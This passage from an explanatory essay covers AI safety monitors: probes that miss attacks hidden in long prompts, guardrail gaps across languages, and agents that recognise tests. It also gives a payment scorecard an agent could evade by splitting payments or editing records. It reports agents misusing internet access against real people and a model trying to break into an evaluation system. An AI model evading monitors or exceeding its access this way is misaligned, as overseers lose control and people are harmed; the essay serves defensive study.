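| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
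| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The simplest probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. A 100-token attack hidden in 900,000 tokens of code makes up only one part in 9,000 of the score. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still misses most of these attacks.

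Taking the highest running average finds the hidden attacks, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations, since one suspicious passage is enough. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which works much better. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much. (The percentages in the last column fit a test set of only about 61 conversations, so small differences there mean little.)

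Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included some. In these attacks, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes malicious over several turns, so there may be no single message that looks very bad.

The same choice between averaging and searching would arise with a scorecard. Suppose a condition on the scam card is wrongly ticked in one of every 1,000 passages of 100 tokens. This hardly matters in a short message, but a 900,000-token document has 9,000 passages, so that condition will almost certainly be ticked by mistake somewhere, and the others probably will be too. A person could easily fix this by requiring all the conditions to hold on the same page. The card would then miss a scam that spreads its demands over several pages, but anyone reading the card could see that gap.

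### Other languages

Conditions also change for a monitor when a service gains users who write in other languages. WildGuard, for example, had failures in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests without a separate guard model, using 61 combinations of model and settings in ten languages. Of these combinations, 22 failed most often in English, although models are usually expected to be least safe in languages with little training data. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models were closer to the usual expectation and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Very few of the refusals came from a model failing to understand the question.

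A developer therefore can't apply one correction to all languages other than English. It has to test each language, and preferably each kind of harm, because the gaps specific to particular prompts clustered in areas such as theft and weapons.

A card based on English word lists would fail badly on Bengali messages, but the failure would be easy to notice because almost every message would score zero. If a language model fills in the card, the same points apply in any language, but the model may tick items less accurately in some languages, and nothing on the card would show this.

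### Replacing the model underneath

Safety monitors have a cause of drift that medical and credit scores don't. A probe reads the activations of one model. When the developer replaces that model, the new one arranges its activations differently, so activation 2,107 no longer measures what it did before. The developer has to run its labelled examples through the new model, record the activations, fit a new probe, choose a new threshold and test it again, even if users keep sending the same messages.

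GAVEL would need part of this work. Its written rule for phishing could stay the same, but its developers would have to retrain the detector that decides whether a conversation contains "create content", because that detector also reads activations. A scorecard on the text of users' requests needs no refitting when the monitored model changes. Someone should check a scorecard on the model's answers, however, because the new model may phrase harmful answers differently.

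The easiest change to overlook is an upgrade to the language model that fills in the card. The conditions and points stay the same, but the new model may classify a public library as an official authority when the old one didn't. To catch this, the developer can run both versions on the same few thousand messages and compare their ticks for each condition.

### Noticing that a monitor has drifted

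Hospitals eventually learn which patients died, but a refusal classifier's operator rarely learns whether someone it refused would have caused harm, and it doesn't hear about most of the harmful requests it answers. Van Calster and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in medicine, where a warning looks mistaken in the records if doctors act on it and save the patient.

Reviewers can track false alarms fairly easily by reading a sample of what the monitor flags, but missed harm is much harder to track. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, a random sample would need about a million exchanges to include 100 harmful ones. Few developers could label that many by hand. Developers can instead plant known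 harmful requests and count how many the monitor misses, but this will show drift only if someone keeps the planted requests up to date with what real attackers do.

A readable card may make an odd change in the flagged messages easier to explain, but it gives no warning of a new kind of attack that meets none of its conditions.

### Editing a card or retraining a classifier

Suppose banks start asking customers by text to confirm their details by the end of the day. The scam card would flag these messages because they claim official authority (+2), ask for personal details (+2) and set a deadline (+1), for a total of 5. An operator could cut the points for asking for payment or details from 2 to 1.

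With only sixteen patterns, the operator can work out exactly what this edit does. It changes the verdict on only two of them. Both contain a request for payment or details and a deadline, but one has a claim of authority and no threat, while the other has a threat and no claim of authority. The bank's texts now get through, but so does any scam that fits either pattern. Someone has to decide whether that is worth it, and they can check past messages to see how many scams fit each pattern.

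Nobody can list the effects of retraining an opaque classifier. For example, Anthropic's fix for one way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards also led to more flags on harmless coding. Retraining can alter verdicts even when the data stay the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points could perform quite differently, so they trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

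Retraining doesn't require anyone to understand what changed. Given enough new examples, a classifier can learn a pattern that no reviewer has described, whereas an operator can only edit a card in response to a problem that someone has recognised. However, *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* says hospitals usually avoid refitting a model on new data alone, because there is often little new data and the model may overfit it. The alternatives it lists include recalibrating the old model and adding new inputs, both of which are easy to do with a card.

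Edits by hand can also go wrong over time. Even if each edit is sensible, after twenty of them the card is no longer the best available for its length, and the first edit already makes the table of risks beside it out of date. Giving threats more points doesn't help if the language model misses threats written in Bengali. An operator could edit the card on the day a problem appears, then refit the points and the table after labelling enough recent messages.

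## Where does human checking break down for capable AI systems?

An operator can change the points on a scam scorecard in a day, but that doesn't help if the language model filling it in ticks the wrong conditions. Checking is even harder when the monitored system is very capable, because it can spread harm over many ordinary steps, do work that reviewers don't understand, and behave differently when it recognises a test. Scoring rules are more promising for computer records of an AI agent's actions, such as payments and file changes, because nobody has to interpret those from text.

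### Five conditions at 95%

Suppose a card has five conditions, and the feature extractor evaluates each one correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten conditions, the figure is 60%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each.

A wrong tick doesn't always change the verdict. On the scam card from the first section, a message that meets all four conditions scores 7, and the service still flags it if the extractor misses any one of them. If the extractor is 95% accurate on each condition, the service flags 98.6% of such messages.

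Messages that should score just below the flagging threshold are a bigger problem. If the correct score for the library's message is 3, one false tick for authority or a penalty is enough to flag it. The service would wrongly flag about 9% of messages like this one, and honest organisations send a lot of them.

Rules that join elements with AND tolerate fewer missed detections, because missing any one element means missing the case. GAVEL's detector found its elements 95.5% of the time on average when it read the outputs of the monitored model's attention layers, but only 82.3% of the time when Rozenfeld and colleagues had it read a different part of the network. If errors are independent, the same written rule requiring two elements would catch about 91% of cases with the first detector and 68% with the second.

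Real errors tend to occur together. An extractor that reads Bengali badly may miss every condition in the same message. It would then fill in more than 77% of cards perfectly, but its mistakes would mostly affect people who write in Bengali.

Defenders of scorecards can answer that extractors keep improving and that people can audit each narrow condition by sampling. "Threatens a penalty" is easier to judge than "is harmful", so reviewers can label a sample of messages and compare their labels with the extractor's. Estimating an accuracy of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 messages per condition. Five conditions would need 2,300 judgements, or about 19 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Most developers could repeat that for every new extractor.

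However, a random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If 4% of messages contain a threat, 460 messages include about 18 threats, which is too few to estimate how many the extractor misses, so the auditor has to look for more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did something similar for a monitor that detects AI models cheating in tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its misses using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

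Auditors can also sample an opaque guard model's verdicts, but the card lets them see which condition went wrong. This is most useful for a narrow monitor. A general monitor probably needs more conditions, and each one adds auditing work and another chance of a wrong tick. The accuracy lost by using named concepts also seemed to increase with the breadth of the task.

### Harm spread over many steps

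Suppose a company asks an AI agent to prepare a sales presentation. The agent exports the customer list, copies it to a folder for marketing material, and later makes the folder public so that an outside designer can see the slides. Together, these steps publish the customer list, but a monitor that scored them separately would pass all three because each is normal in an office.

Agents now complete tasks long enough for the limits of human checking to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models in November. *AI Can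 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, so these figures don't mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person a few days. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the scale is uneven, with the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step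 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, which leaves a reviewer less time to step in.

An agent can do harm even if it does its job badly or never finishes it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs.

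METR distinguishes a long task from a collection of short ones, which helps explain why step-by-step monitoring fails. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them out. A reviewer could also check those problems one at a time. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. A reviewer without that history might be unable to judge even a single step.

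The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to the history. GAVEL already does this within a conversation, where its operator chooses how far back a tick still counts. For the office agent, a rule could block making a folder public if it has ever held customer data. But someone has to think of each dangerous combination in advance, which is difficult because an agent with 30 kinds of action can combine them in 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, even ignoring order.

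A rule about results avoids some of this. If the company forbids customer data in any public folder, the rule applies however the agent put it there. This works when someone can state the forbidden result and a computer can detect it. It works much less well for a result like "the research contains a subtle error that favours one supplier".

### Conditions that reviewers can't judge

In specialist work, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a condition holds. Suppose a card for code changes includes the condition "makes the fraud detector less accurate". A reviewer could spot a line that switches the detector off, but might not notice a small change to a formula that makes the detector miss one kind of fraud. More reviewers will have this problem as models improve. AISI, which had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, reported that AI systems were becoming competitive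 with human experts.

The argument that people can audit each condition by sampling is weaker when the auditor misses damage that the feature extractor detects. Suppose 10 of 100 code changes damage the fraud detector, and the extractor finds eight of them with no false alarms. The auditor recognises only three, all among those eight.

| | True value | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging changes | 10 | 3 |
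| Extractor's recall | 80% | 100% |
| Extractor's precision | 100% | 38% |

The auditor would conclude that the extractor misses nothing but raises too many false alarms, when the opposite is true. If the developer then retrained the extractor on the auditor's labels, it would probably get worse. The same problem can arise when an extractor reads activations, as in GAVEL's test on deceptive marketing, because a reviewer who sees only the text may be unable to confirm a correct tick.

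One remedy is again to plant known cases. A programmer who deliberately adds a fault to a code change knows the right answer, so the audit doesn't depend on anyone's ability to find the fault. But a very capable system might introduce kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

Another option is to replace the specialist judgement with something a non-specialist can verify. A reviewer who can't read a fraud detector's code can run it on 500 known frauds before and after a code change and compare how many it catches. Someone who isn't a biologist can check whether a database search matched a requested protein to a listed toxin. These checks would miss a new kind of fraud or an unlisted toxin, but they are often the best a reviewer can do, and they leave results that others can check.

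Some work has no such test. Faisal describes how METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. METR's staff had to score the designs themselves, and they judged none of them good enough to use. They could judge the designs because they were still better at the task than the models. If the models overtake them, the staff might give a good design a low score because they don't understand it, or give a flawed one a high score because they miss the flaw.

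### Systems that recognise a test

AI models may change their behaviour when they know how they will be scored, as people do. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

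A developer may learn less from a clean test result if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent acts harmfully in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. Now suppose the agent recognised 2,700 of the tests and behaved well because of it. Only the other 300 are evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound rises to 1%. If it recognised every test, the results give no upper bound. This calculation is pessimistic because noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but the developer may not know how pessimistic it is.

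A monitor's recall in tests may not predict its recall in use. A scoring rule that catches 90% of the harmful actions in tests may catch far fewer in use if the model acts harmfully only in situations that the tests didn't include.

A short public rule is probably easier for a model to evade than an opaque classifier, because the model could read the rule in the developer's own documentation. If the developer penalises the model during training whenever the rule flags it, the model may also learn to avoid the rule's conditions instead of the harm. This could happen with an opaque monitor too, but with a rule the developer can at least see which condition the model has stopped meeting, then read some of its work to find out whether the harm has stopped as well.

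Developers can make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI notes that test environments need realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested. Developers can also rely less on tests by monitoring models while they do real work, as OpenAI does during training and internal use.

Monitoring actions may help more than either. A model can easily reword a message, but it can't spend money or contact an outside computer without taking an action that could be monitored. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests that was accidentally impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an external service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. No damage followed, and AISI could tell that something was wrong without inferring the model's intentions from its words.

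### A rule for an agent's payments

Computers already record many of an agent's actions in a structured form, including the permissions it used, the files it changed, the sums it spent and the recipients. Checking whether a payment was above £5,000, for example, doesn't require a language model. These records resemble the tables of data used in medicine and credit, where well-built short scores lost little accuracy.

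Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and checks every payment request with this card, whose points are invented:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The recipient's bank details changed in the past 30 days | +4 |
| The company first paid this recipient less than 30 days ago, or never | +2 |
| No approved order covers the payment | +2 |
| The payment would bring this week's total for the recipient above £5,000 | +2 |
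| **Hold the payment for a person at** | **4 or more** |

The agent asks to pay a regular caterer £2,400 for an approved order. This request scores 0, so the payment goes through. The agent then asks to pay a regular cleaning company £640, also for an approved order, but the company's account number changed nine days ago. This request scores 4, so someone phones the company to confirm the new number. Only four of the sixteen possible patterns let a payment through: the one with no conditions met, and the three with only a single two-point condition met.

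The running total catches some harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose the agent pays a new consultant £900 at a time under an approved order. The first five payments score 2 each and go through. The sixth would bring the week's total to £5,400, so it scores 4 and the system holds it, but the consultant has already received £4,500.

Anyone who reads the card can find a larger gap. An agent could pay ten new recipients £4,500 each, £45,000 in total, without triggering a hold. The company can close this gap by applying the last condition to the week's combined total for all new recipients. The card would then hold the sixth £900 payment, whether it went to the first consultant or to someone else.

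The agent may know this rule and could then keep every payment under the limit, so the company should set the limit at an amount it could afford to lose. The company must also not let the agent create or edit the records that the card depends on. If the agent can approve orders, or edit the date on which a supplier's bank details changed, it can get almost any payment past the card. Many firms similarly don't let one employee both approve an invoice and pay it.

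The number of false alarms looks manageable. If the company makes 2,000 payments a week and 1% go to suppliers with new bank details, that condition leads to 20 phone calls a week, which take an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each. An accountant could also reproduce every input and verdict from the company's records, which isn't possible when a language model fills in the card.

Even so, the card doesn't show what the money is for. If the agent hires an honest consultant to do something harmful, the payment looks the same as any other. In the terms used earlier for medical and credit scores, using a simple card to score the columns can lose little accuracy, but reducing events to those columns may already have lost a lot. A chat model that answers a dangerous question leaves no record comparable to a payment, so a refusal classifier still has to analyze the text.

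The evidence for rules of this kind comes mostly from outside AI. Rozenfeld and colleagues took inspiration from cybersecurity, where defenders have long written and shared readable rules through tools such as Snort and YARA. For AI agents, the usual practice is to have another frontier model review the agent's actions and its written reasoning about them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A company could use both, with the card holding certain payments regardless of the other model's output.

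### Can the extractor be made readable?

For monitors that have to read text, some researchers are trying to make the neural network itself easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which gives a person some chance of tracing what it does.

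The models learned from Python code. The researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance above a set level. The remaining part, which they call a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part uses the first signal to find the mark, then copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuits.

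Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects each opening bracket and averages that signal over the whole text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, because they dilute the average, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too. The simplest Gemini probe failed for much the same reason when a short attack appeared in a very long prompt, but researchers discovered that problem by testing.

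Models this readable are much less capable. At a fixed total size, a sparser model is worse at predicting text. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues haven't found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama-Guard-3-8B has at least roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

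Human checking could take too long even for a safety monitor that is less capable than a frontier model. Researchers spent about a day checking each of these three circuits, which they had chosen for their apparent simplicity, and choosing a quotation mark is a far simpler task than recognising a threat. If "threatens a penalty" depended on 200 equally simple circuits, checking that one condition would take a researcher most of a year.

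The four main components in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone who understood the circuit completely could still be surprised by what those components do on other text. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a person who can explain many of the weights separately still can't work out a verdict by hand.

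Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss of capability by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at each layer. People could then study the sparse model while the ordinary one kept doing the work. Their results are preliminary, and Rudin's objection to explanations applies here too, since the sparse model may differ from the original in the case a reviewer cares about. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research.

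Less drastic designs lose less accuracy but are harder to read. The classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe on some categories of harmful prompt, but it uses combinations of activations that have no names.

For now, sparse models may be more useful for finding faults than for making decisions. The bracket problem first showed up in a small model that people could read, and it turned out to affect ordinary models too. A developer could look for other weaknesses in a sparse model, then test its opaque monitor for each one.
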